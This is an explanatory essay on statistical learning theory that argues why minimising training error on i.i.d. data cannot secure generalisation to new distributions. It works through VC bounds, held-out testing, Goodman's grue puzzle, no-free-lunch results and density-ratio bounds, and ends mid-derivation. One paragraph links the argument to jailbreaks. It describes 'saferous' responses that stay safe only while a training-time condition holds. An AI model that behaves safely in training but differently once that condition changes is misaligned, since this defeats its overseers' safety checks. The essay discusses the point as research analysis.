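# Why minimising training error on i.i.d. data cannot by itself secure generalisation to new distributions

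## Training error, i.i.d. samples and what a standard guarantee covers

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from labelled examples. For instance, a program receives photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", searches a large collection of possible rules, and returns one that classifies all or nearly all of them correctly. Since those photographs already have labels, the purpose of the rule is to classify new ones. Doing this well is called generalisation.

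A predictor trained on photographs may be used on new photographs from the same source, or on photographs from a different camera, country or decade. Statistical learning theory explains the first case well. The second case requires out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which means low error on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. The training distribution is the one that produced the examples, and the test distribution is the one on which people later use the predictor. The theory's account of the first case does not extend to the second, for a reason that follows from the definitions.

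*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the toy example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using training photographs that all happen to have a red top-left pixel.

### Hypotheses, loss and risk

A hypothesis is a function $h$ from inputs to predictions. Here it takes a grid of pixel values and outputs "cat" or "dog". The hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hypotheses the learner can choose from. A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction $h(x)$ is when the correct label is $y$. For classifiers, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

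Write $P$ for the distribution that produces photographs together with their labels. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on that distribution:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(h(x), y).$$

With the 0–1 loss this is just the probability of mislabelling the next photograph. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What the learner has is a sample of $m$ labelled photographs, and on that it can compute the empirical risk, also called the training error:

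$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns the hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest $\hat{R}$. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) describes it as replacing the expected risk, which cannot be computed, with the average over the training sample, and then minimising that average. Least squares and maximum likelihood are instances of ERM, so it covers much of ordinary statistics and most of machine learning.

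The substitution relies on an assumption about where the data come from. In Vapnik's set-up, the inputs arrive independently from a "fixed but unknown distribution", which makes them i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Independence means that one photograph carries no information about which comes next. Identical distribution means that all the photographs come from the same $P$, and the assumption also covers the photographs the classifier is later used on.

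How reasonable the i.i.d. assumption is depends on the task. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives the example of a bird classifier attached to a fixed camera in a forest, where the assumption roughly holds, at least until word of a rare bird attracts poachers and the population changes. The assumption is less reasonable for a stock predictor whose owner trades on its forecasts, because the result of each trade affects which stock the owner looks at next.

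### The sample bound

If we fixed $h$ before seeing any data, its training error would settle near its risk as we averaged over more samples. But the learner picks $h$ after seeing the sample, and in a rich enough class some useless rule will fit that sample by luck. So a guarantee has to account for the richness of the class.

The standard measure of a hypothesis class's capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those inputs, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules on $n$ measurements have VC dimension $n+1$. The VC dimension can be very different from the number of parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao,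 2026) gives the example of the sign of $\sin(ax)$, which has one adjustable parameter, $a$, but infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can match any labelling of well-chosen points.

The classic theorem comes from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). In the form that Aaronson and colleagues give it, suppose the true labelling rule $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. Then there is a constant $C$ such that whenever

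$$m \;\ge\; \frac{C\,\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

a sample of $m$ independent draws from $P$ is trustworthy with a chance of at least $1-\delta$. Trustworthy means here that every hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees with $f$ on the whole sample also agrees with $f$ on a fresh draw from $P$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

Note the "every". It does not matter which perfect-scoring rule the learner returns, or why.

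Blumer and colleagues also give an explicit sample size, with $d$ for the VC dimension and logarithms to base 2:

$$m = \max\left(\frac{4}{\epsilon}\log\frac{2}{\delta},\; \frac{8d}{\epsilon}\log\frac{13}{\epsilon}\right).$$

For a linear rule on 99 measurements of each photograph, $d = 100$, and the formula gives about 128,000 photographs for at most 5% error with 99% confidence. This means that if we collect that many, there is at least a 99% chance that every rule in the class that labels them all correctly will mislabel at most 5% of new photographs from the same source.

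The number of photographs needed depends little on the confidence required, more on the accuracy, and most on the richness of the class of rules. Cutting the permitted chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million leaves the number at 128,000, because $\delta$ appears only in the first term, which rises from about 600 to about 1,700 and is still much smaller than the second. Halving the error to 2.5% raises the number to about 289,000. A linear rule on the raw pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image has $d = 10{,}001$ and needs almost 13 million photographs at 5% error.

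What if no rule in the class is perfect, as with blurred photographs or careless labels? Vapnik gives a version for that case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis has a true error no greater than its training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2m/d)+1) - \ln\delta}{m}}.$$

With $d = 100$ and 128,000 photographs, the extra term is about 8 percentage points, so the guarantee is weaker than before but still meaningful.

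These numbers are pessimistic, and later work has tightened the bounds from both sides. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) collects lower bounds showing that the number of samples any learner needs must grow at least in proportion to $d/\epsilon$. At the settings above, these bounds require only 88 photographs, well below the earlier numbers. Hanneke found an algorithm that removes the remaining logarithmic factor in $1/\epsilon$, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts. These results change how many photographs one needs from $P$, but the guarantee still covers only $P$.

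### Where the proof uses the shared distribution

For a finite class the proof takes a few lines, and Blumer and colleagues include it. Take a bad hypothesis, one with risk above $\epsilon$, and call the set of photographs it mislabels its error region. Each training photograph misses that region with probability below $1-\epsilon$. All $m$ of them miss it with probability at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}.$$

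A rule that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of getting all of 100 photographs right. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate rules, the chance that at least one with an error rate above $\epsilon$ gets all $m$ photographs right is at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\epsilon m}$. This bound is at most $\delta$ once $m$ reaches $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$. For a million candidate rules, 5% error and 99% confidence, 369 photographs are enough.

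Here $\epsilon$ is both the rate at which a bad rule makes mistakes in use and the rate at which training photographs reveal its mistakes. These rates are equal only because training and use share the distribution $P$. If the rule is used on photographs from another distribution $Q$, its error rate in use depends on how much of $Q$ falls in the error region, while the chance that training reveals its mistakes still depends on how much of $P$ does. The argument doesn't relate these two quantities. Aaronson and colleagues identify the same step, noting that the only "input" the classic proof needs is a lower limit on the bad rule's error under the training distribution.

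Infinite classes need a different argument, which also relies on the i.i.d. assumption. Imagine a second sample of $m$ photographs from the same $P$. If a rule has error above $\epsilon$ but makes no mistakes on the first sample, it will more often than not make at least $\epsilon m/2$ mistakes on the second. But all $2m$ photographs are independent draws from one distribution, so every shuffle of them is equally likely, and at most a fraction $2^{-\epsilon m/2}$ of shuffles would put that many mistakes entirely in the second half. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(2em/d)^d$ distinct patterns of mistakes on $2m$ photographs. This count grows only polynomially in $m$ while the fraction shrinks exponentially, so the chance that any rule with error above $\epsilon$ fits the first sample perfectly goes to zero. The shuffling step requires the two halves to be interchangeable,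 so it fails when one half comes from $P$ and the other from $Q$.

### What a held-out test set certifies

For modern neural networks, the VC bound is mostly useless even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Zhao shows that for a simple kind of network with $p$ parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order $p\log p$, which makes the bound informative only when there are more examples than parameters. Many practical networks have far more parameters than examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet they still generalise, and the bound does not explain why.

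So practitioners measure instead. They split the labelled photographs at random, train on one part and score the finished classifier on the rest. For a classifier that nobody adjusted after looking at the held-out part, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the score on $N$ held-out photographs misses the true risk by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 held-out photographs, the measured error lies within about 1.6 percentage points of $R_P(h)$ with 99% confidence, regardless of the model's VC dimension or number of parameters. This is an excellent guarantee that is easy to obtain and requires almost no assumptions, provided engineers do not keep tuning against the same test set until it effectively becomes training data.

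The guarantee also applies only to $P$. Random splitting makes it valid, but also ensures that the held-out photographs share the incidental features of the training photographs. All of them have a red top-left pixel, so a classifier that would behave erratically if that pixel were yellow can score the same as one that would ignore the change. Testing on more photographs from $P$ would shrink the 1.6-point margin but would not reveal how either classifier handles a yellow pixel. Cho identifies the equality of the two distributions as the key assumption behind reporting test accuracy.

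The assumption often fails visibly. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) reports that accuracy figures do not replicate from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, although model rankings replicate surprisingly well.

### Risk on other distributions

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. A photograph with a yellow top-left pixel lies outside the support of the cat-and-dog training distribution, even if the cat in it looks ordinary.

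Distributions can also differ when every new input lies within the support of the training distribution. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones, and 95% of the training distribution is daytime. Its risk on that distribution is 2.45%. On a wildlife camera that takes 95% of its photographs at night, its risk is about 28.6%. This is covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur while the correct label for each input stays the same. The yellow pixel is a more severe case of covariate shift, because the new inputs had no chance of occurring in training. In other shifts the labelling rule itself changes, and then fitting the old rule perfectly can increase the classifier's errors.

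To talk about many possible destinations at once, Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses environments. An environment $e$ is one of several distributions $P^e$ over the same kind of data, such as one hospital or one type of camera, and $R^e(h)$ is the risk of $h$ there. Given a family $\mathcal{E}$ of environments that might matter, the worst-case OOD risk is

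$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(h) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(h).$$

The average form weights each environment by how probable it is:

$$\int_{\mathcal{E}} R^e(h)\,p(e)\,de.$$

Which classifier is better can depend on whether we compare average or worst-case error across environments. Suppose one classifier mislabels 2% of photographs in two environments and 20% in a third, while another mislabels 10% in all three. With the environments weighted equally, the first has a lower average error (8% against 10%) but a higher worst-case error (20% against 10%).

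Arjovsky mostly uses the maximum, but concedes that one hopelessly noisy environment can dominate it and hide real differences elsewhere. The average requires $p(e)$, and people who know roughly what might change can rarely express that knowledge as a probability distribution. Both require choosing the family of environments $\mathcal{E}$. Zhao notes that a family broad enough to include arbitrary labellings makes the goal impossible, while a narrow one may leave out the shift that occurs.

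Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) has no term for a change in distribution. It was designed for the i.i.d. case and, as Arjovsky points out, was never meant as a method for new distributions.

### Inductive bias

Many hypotheses can have the same lowest training error, but the learner returns only one. Inductive bias is whatever makes it return that one rather than another that fits the data equally well, whether or not anyone intended that preference.

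A learner might score photographs by $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements of the image. If its only training photograph has measurements $(1, 2)$ and a target score of 2, any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$ fit perfectly. There are infinitely many such minimisers, and ERM provides no basis for choosing among them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. When it starts at zero and takes very small steps, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, a result that Zhao sets out for this kind of problem. In this example, that solution is $(0.4, 0.8)$.

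If we instead write each weight as the square of another number and run the same procedure on those numbers from a small positive start, it approaches the non-negative solution with the smallest sum, $(0, 1)$. Both solutions have zero training error on the same data with the same loss, so training error cannot distinguish them. On a new photograph with measurements $(1, 0)$, the first set of weights gives a score of 0.4 and the second gives approximately 0. An engineer caused this difference by choosing how to write the weights, quite possibly without realising there was a choice to make.

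## The argument: training error cannot separate hypotheses that agree on the training distribution

Training error depends only on a hypothesis's predictions for inputs that the training distribution can produce. Two hypotheses that agree on all of those inputs therefore have the same training error, even if they disagree on other inputs.

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $S$ its support. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two hypotheses in the learner's class that agree on every input in $S$ but disagree on some input $x^*$ outside it. Suppose no hypothesis in the class has lower training error than these two.

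1. The two hypotheses have equal risk on $P$. Every input that $P$ produces lies in $S$, where their predictions coincide, so their losses coincide too and $R_P(h_1) = R_P(h_2)$.
2. They have equal training error on every sample from $P$, however large. For each example, $\ell(h_1(x_i), y_i) = \ell(h_2(x_i), y_i)$, so the averages match exactly.
3. A learner that sees only these losses has no reason to prefer $h_1$ to $h_2$. ERM permits either, so something other than training error must decide: the order of the search, the starting weights, a penalty on complexity or a coin toss.
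4. Whichever one the learner returns, it is wrong every time on some test distribution. Let $Q_1$ produce only the input $x^*$, with $h_1(x^*)$ as the correct label, and let $Q_2$ produce only $x^*$, with $h_2(x^*)$ as the correct label. Then $h_1$ has no error on $Q_1$ and 100% error on $Q_2$, and $h_2$ has the reverse. The training data are the same in both cases.

Step 4 still holds if the learner chooses at random in step 3. A learner that returns $h_1$ with probability $p$ and $h_2$ otherwise has an expected error of $1-p$ on $Q_1$ and $p$ on $Q_2$, and at least one of these is 50% or more.

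Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call it well known that ERM and i.i.d. data cannot achieve OOD generalisation on their own. Their reason is that the training objective does not constrain a model outside the training distribution.

### More data, held-out data and other losses

Collecting more photographs from the same source does not help to choose between the two hypotheses. Even an infinite sample would reveal only $P$, meaning which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels, and both hypotheses fit $P$ equally well.

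More data can separate two hypotheses if the inputs on which they disagree are rare under $P$, but not if those inputs have zero probability. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 has a yellow top-left pixel, and a faulty classifier mislabels exactly those photographs. A sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the faulty classifier has the same training error as a correct one. With a million photographs, that chance falls to about 0.005%. If the source never produces a photograph with a yellow top-left pixel, the two classifiers have the same training error at every sample size.

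Held-out photographs also come from $P$, so they cannot break the tie. Neither can cross-validation, which repeats the random split and averages the results. Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy cannot identify the model that will do best on a new distribution without an added assumption, and note that parts of the literature suggest otherwise. They also argue that scaling up data and architectures alone cannot supply the missing knowledge. The tie argument backs this claim as long as the extra data come from $P$, but data from new sources change $P$ and can enlarge its support.

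Changing the loss does not separate the two hypotheses if the new loss also depends only on the prediction and the label. This is true of squared error, log loss, and a loss that penalises calling a dog a cat ten times as heavily as other errors. The two hypotheses make the same predictions throughout training, so they tie under all of these losses, and they still tie if some examples are given more weight than others. A penalty on the hypothesis itself, such as the sum of its squared weights, can break the tie, but the choice then comes from the penalty, which is an inductive bias.

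### The red pixel

In the cat-and-dog example from Aaronson and colleagues, every training photograph has a red top-left pixel. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule is $x$, and the rival rule is $x \oplus y$ (XOR), which equals 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1.

| Photograph | Occurs in training | Answer of rule $x$ | Answer of rule $x \oplus y$ |
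|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | No | Dog | Cat |

The XOR rule is right on every photograph in training and wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues add that a neural network can represent the two rules almost equally easily. Searching the training data for suspicious correlations would not find the problem either, because a pixel that never changes is not correlated with anything.

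The number of tied rules grows quickly. Suppose ten pixels never change in training, and each could take one other colour. For any subset of the ten, there is a rule that swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" whenever an odd number of pixels in that subset have changed. That makes 1,024 rules, all with zero training error. On a photograph of a cat in which at least one of the ten pixels has changed, 512 rules output "cat" and 512 output "dog".

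The sample bound from learning theory depends on the richness of the hypothesis class, but it does not count against the XOR rule. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) includes a short proof that XORing every rule in a class with the same fixed function leaves the VC dimension unchanged, because this relabels the patterns the class can produce without merging any two of them. A class of ordinary photograph rules therefore needs the same number of samples as the class formed by XORing each of those rules with the pixel colour. As Aaronson and colleagues put it, we can fix the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class, and OOD generalisation will still succeed or fail depending on which hypotheses the algorithm favours by default.

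### Grue and Hume

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this puzzle in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means blue until then and green thereafter. Every observation that supports "emeralds are green" supports "emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds after that date, which nobody has seen, so the date plays the same role as the pixel.

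Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived, with an arbitrary date built into it, by arguing that this depends on the vocabulary one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue until January 1, 2030 and bleen thereafter. The pixel example has the same symmetry. If photographs are described by $u = x \oplus y$ and $y$, the XOR rule is simply $u$, and the ordinary rule becomes $u \oplus y$.

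Ebtekar and colleagues apply this argument to AI safety. They consider any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Training a model on safe responses trains it equally well on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, techniques for getting a language model to break its rules, amount to introducing such a condition.

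Goodman's puzzle builds on David Hume's older question of what justifies drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present Hume's argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify induction, because we can suppose without contradiction that a pattern will stop. Experience cannot justify it without circularity, because trusting induction on its past record already uses induction. The tie argument corresponds to the point about logic, since the training data contradict neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$. The circularity problem arises when a learner tries to learn its bias from earlier tasks.

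Goodman's puzzle remains even if Hume's reasoner can assume that nature is uniform. The reasoner would still not know whether emeralds will stay green or stay grue, since both predictions continue a pattern that fits all the evidence.

Statistical learning theory avoids Hume's problem of induction by assuming that the data are i.i.d. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that nobody can test empirically, even in principle. The tie argument holds even if the training data and any held-out data satisfy the assumption. The problem it describes arises only when someone uses the predictor on a different distribution.

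### Counting the functions that fit

When there are finitely many inputs and outputs, we can count the hypotheses that tie. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues show that exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit these observations, and that at any unseen input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions give each of the $k$ possible outputs. This is because a function that fits the data can take any of $k$ values at each of the $n-m$ unseen inputs, and fixing its value at one of them leaves $n-m-1$ free choices.

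Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. $19^{16}$ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit these three pairs. They divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each.

Most people would guess $f_1(x) = x$, which sends 0 to 0. But consider

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}.$$

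The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ fits the data perfectly. The two functions disagree at all 16 other inputs, including 0, which $f_2$ maps to 9.

A standard response is to restrict the learner to a small class of functions. The straight lines $a_1x + a_0$ modulo 19 form a class of 361 functions, of which only $f_1$ fits all three observations. But the functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ modulo 19 also form a class of 361, of which only $f_2$ fits. ERM reaches zero training error in either class, and a sample bound that depends on the size of the class is the same for both. Restricting the class therefore replaces the choice between functions with a choice between classes, which training error does not settle either.

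If the learner keeps all 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, exactly 19 of them fit the data. They have the form $x + c(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ for $c$ from 0 to 18, and each gives a different answer at 0. So even with this modest class, the data rule out none of the 19 possible answers at 0.

The count includes every input the learner has not yet seen, while the tie argument concerns inputs it can never see in training. If the training distribution picks uniformly from all 19 inputs, one further example has an 84% chance of separating $f_1$ from $f_2$, but if it produces only 4, 8 and 11, no number of further examples will separate them.

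Ebtekar and colleagues also consider how a Bayesian and a frequentist would handle the problem. A Bayesian who begins by treating all functions as equally likely still assigns probability 1/19 to each answer at 0 after seeing the training data. A frequentist might pick a function that fits the training data at random, test it on held-out inputs, and repeat until one passes. With two held-out inputs, only one function in 361 passes, but the predictions of the function that passes are still uniformly random at every input outside the training and test sets.

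### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert developed a similar count into the best-known result in this area. He measures error only on inputs that were not in the training sample. If we average over all possible target functions with equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on those inputs. With two labels, that error is 50%, the same as random guessing.

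Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl. After someone has tasted six kinds, there are four ways the remaining two could turn out. Any algorithm's predictions for those two are entirely right in one case, half right in two, and entirely wrong in one.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares a scientist who picks the algorithm with the best cross-validation score to one who picks the algorithm with the worst. Averaged over all target functions, the two do equally well, although Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the second method.

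Critics have mostly attacked the equal weights. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies the crucial step as treating all possible distributions as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount the objection that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, because each new label is a fair coin toss whatever came before. If so, we should expect all algorithms to do equally badly there.

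Wolpert replies that the uniform weighting is a tool for proving results and not a belief about the world. Saying that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) lends this some support by noting that every algorithm also has the same loss under certain non-uniform distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every purely data-driven algorithm needs a bias, but deny that all algorithms are therefore equivalent. They think Wolpert has to justify the uniform weights and has not done so.

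The tie argument does not depend on this dispute, because it involves no averaging. It needs two hypotheses that agree on the support of the training distribution and differ on at least one input outside it. Even if an engineer is certain that "cat" is a billion times more likely than "cat XOR pixel colour", the two rules have equal training error, so the engineer's preference must come from something other than training error.

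This argument is closest to a weaker theorem that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend in place of Wolpert's. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. Like the argument here, the theorem needs no distribution over functions. They add that ERM does not really work from data alone, because it also takes a hypothesis class as input, and the choice of class carries a bias. Relative to that class, minimising the training error has a justification that maximising it lacks. I.i.d. guarantees are likewise relative to the class, but choosing a class that contains both $h_1$ and $h_2$ does not decide between them.

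In *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, written in 1999, Baxter (2019) raises a further objection to Wolpert's theorem that helps the argument here. He points out that the theorem's test inputs depend on which inputs landed in the training sample. If the test distribution is fixed, as is normal, the theorem's assumptions hold only when the training and test distributions have no inputs in common. Baxter considers this case of little interest, and compares it to training a network to recognise faces by showing it handwritten characters.

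This is right as a defence of ordinary machine learning. When the two distributions overlap, one can escape the theorem's conclusion without assuming anything about the target function. But Baxter's comparison makes disjoint distributions sound more unusual than they are. Photographs with a red top-left pixel and photographs with a yellow one have no inputs in common, yet nobody would think it odd to train on one set and test on the other. If a hospital's scanner stamps its serial number in the corner of every image, replacing the scanner produces a test distribution that is disjoint from the training distribution.

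### When the data favour the wrong hypothesis

Minimising training error can lead to a bad predictor when the wrong hypothesis ties with the right one on training error, and also when the wrong hypothesis has strictly lower training error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates these two cases, which call for different remedies.

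They call it a structural failure when the best predictor on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. Their example is a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, sometimes using information that the image did not contain, so the ink added predictive information in training. The ink would be missing in use, because the network is supposed to help doctors make that judgement.

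Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network can reach 90% accuracy from the lesion's appearance alone and 96% from appearance and ink together. Given enough data, ERM will select the network that uses the ink, because it is six points more accurate on the training distribution. Collecting more images from the same clinics makes this outcome more certain.

In an underspecified failure, the training procedure could return many predictors with about the same held-out accuracy. At least one may behave as intended, but the accuracy figures do not identify which. Teney and colleagues give the example of birds photographed in nature and cars photographed in cities. Often a classifier can get the labels right from either the object's shape or the background, and without a labelled image such as a bird in a street scene, the data do not show which one the labels refer to.

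D'Amour and colleagues show how this can happen even when the model is exactly right. They simulate an epidemic with a standard model in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The two unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$. The early data therefore determine this difference but barely constrain $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

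For instance, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$, so the early case counts look nearly the same. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the slow-recovery case, against 4.5% in the fast-recovery case. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the starting guess for $D$ determined the forecast, with predicted peaks that could differ by orders of magnitude. Later data would show which forecast is right, but a health ministry needs the forecast before then. Epidemiologists therefore use outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

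The two failures also look different when the network is retrained. If the cause is structural, retraining should reproduce the same defect, because the defect lowers training error. If the cause is underspecification, runs that differ only in their random starting point can behave differently on new data, and D'Amour and colleagues measured such differences in several kinds of production-grade system. To make a network ignore the ink, engineers must accept a higher error on the training distribution, but choosing the bird-shape rule over the background rule does not raise that error, since both rules have the same error there.

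### What the argument does not prove

Step 4 proves only that a bad test distribution exists, not that ERM will fail on a new distribution or that it usually fails. People may never use the predictor on the bad distribution. The learner may also choose the right hypothesis among those that tie, by luck or because its inductive bias suits the problem. Aaronson and colleagues do not expect a practical system to fail in the red-pixel example. They chose it because the classic theorems cannot explain even a success that everyone takes for granted.

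The counting proposition does not yield a failure rate either. Only one in 19 of the functions that fit the training data gives the correct answer at 0, whatever that answer is. But a learner has a one-in-19 chance of being right only if the world or the learner draws functions uniformly, and there is little reason to believe that either does.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a stronger claim in a theorem about ERM on a single environment. According to one part of the theorem, ERM converges to the predictor with the lowest risk in that environment, which need not have the lowest worst-case risk across environments. This follows from the definitions. But the tie argument does not support the theorem's other claim, that ERM fails whenever the training environment contains spurious correlations. If shape and background both predict "bird" perfectly,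 ERM permits the shape rule as much as the background rule. Failure is certain only under extra conditions, such as those in the ink example, where the spurious feature improves accuracy beyond what the legitimate features allow.

The argument could be called trivial. Each of its four steps is elementary, and Baxter thinks it obvious that nothing follows about test inputs that have no overlap with the training inputs. One could go further and object that the argument only repeats Hume's scepticism, which applies to all learning and so can't be a special problem for new distributions.

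The complaint about Hume leaves out the fact that data can separate hypotheses that disagree within the training distribution. If two hypotheses disagree on 5% of the inputs that $P$ produces, a few hundred i.i.d. examples will almost certainly include one on which they differ. But no amount of data from $P$ can separate hypotheses that disagree only outside its support.

People often act against this argument, even if it seems obvious. They collect more data from the same source to make a model robust, or choose between two models for a new hospital by comparing their accuracy at the old one. Either may work, but only if something besides the training error favours the right hypothesis. In many systems, nobody chose that other factor with the new distribution in mind. D'Amour and colleagues point to starting weights and step-size schedules, which engineers pick to make training run smoothly.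 Changing these can alter what the model does in use without changing its test score.

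## Which assumptions about the new distribution restore a guarantee

The tie argument relies on extreme test distributions. If we assume these don't occur, low error in training can again imply low error in use, though how low depends on the exact assumption.

### No input becomes much more common

Assume covariate shift, so that the correct label for each photograph stays the same. Assume also that no photograph is more than $B$ times as common under the test distribution $Q$ as under the training distribution $P$. Let $E$ be the set of photographs that a classifier $h$ mislabels. Then

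$$R_Q(h) = \sum_{x\in E} Q(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x\in E} B\,P(x) = B\,R_P(h).$$

With $B = 50$, a classifier that has 0.1% error on the training distribution has at most 5% error on the test distribution. The derivation does not use the hypothesis class, the algorithm or its inductive bias, so the bound holds for any classifier.

The wildlife camera's classifier trained on 5% night-time photographs and now receives 95%. If the mix within night and within day stays the same, $B$ is 95/5 = 19. The training risk of 2.45% then limits the new error to about 47%, while the actual error is 28.6%. The bound is loose because some of the training errors were on daytime photographs, which are now rare. For a classifier that errs only at night, the bound is exact, so nobody can improve on the factor $B$ without knowing where the errors fall.

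Multiplying the risk by $B$ also multiplies any uncertainty about it. Ten mistakes on 10,000 held-out photographs give a measured error of 0.1%, but at 99% confidence the true risk could be as high as 0.2%. With $B = 50$, the guarantee is then that the risk on the test distribution is at most 10%.

If the test distribution can produce a photograph that training never could, then $P(x) = 0$ while $Q(x) > 0$, and no finite $B$ exists. If a fraction $u$ of test photographs lie outside the support of $P$ and the rest satisfy $Q(x) \le B\,P(x)$, the test error is at most $B\,R_P(h) + u$, which is still useful when $u$ is small. But in the red-pixel example, if every test photograph has a yellow pixel, $u$ is 1 and the bound holds for any error rate. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such incomplete coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems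 in modern machine learning.

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that the bound may not be useful even when $B$ is finite. If labels are noisy or the class has no perfect rule, the training risk has a minimum above zero, and the bound multiplies that minimum by $B$. A minimum of 3% with $B = 50$ gives a limit of 150%.

### The weight ratio

Aaronson and colleagues use a more forgiving measure, which ignores sets of inputs that are rare at test time. For a tolerated error $\epsilon$, the weight ratio is

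$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge\epsilon} \frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

If no input is more than $B$ times as common at test as in training, the weight ratio $\rho(\epsilon)$ is at least $1/B$. It can also be positive when $B$ is infinite. Suppose all training photographs and 99% of test photographs come from $P$, and the other 1% of test photographs come from a new camera. At $\epsilon = 5\%$ the weight ratio is about 0.81, because the new camera can account for at most a fifth of any set that makes up 5% of the test distribution. At $\epsilon = 1\%$ it is zero, because the new camera's photographs alone make up 1% of the test distribution and never appear in training.

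With this ratio, Aaronson and colleagues extend the sample bound to a new distribution. Assume that the true rule belongs to the class and that $\rho = \rho(\epsilon)$ is positive. Then it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{C\,\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\epsilon\rho}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon\rho}$$

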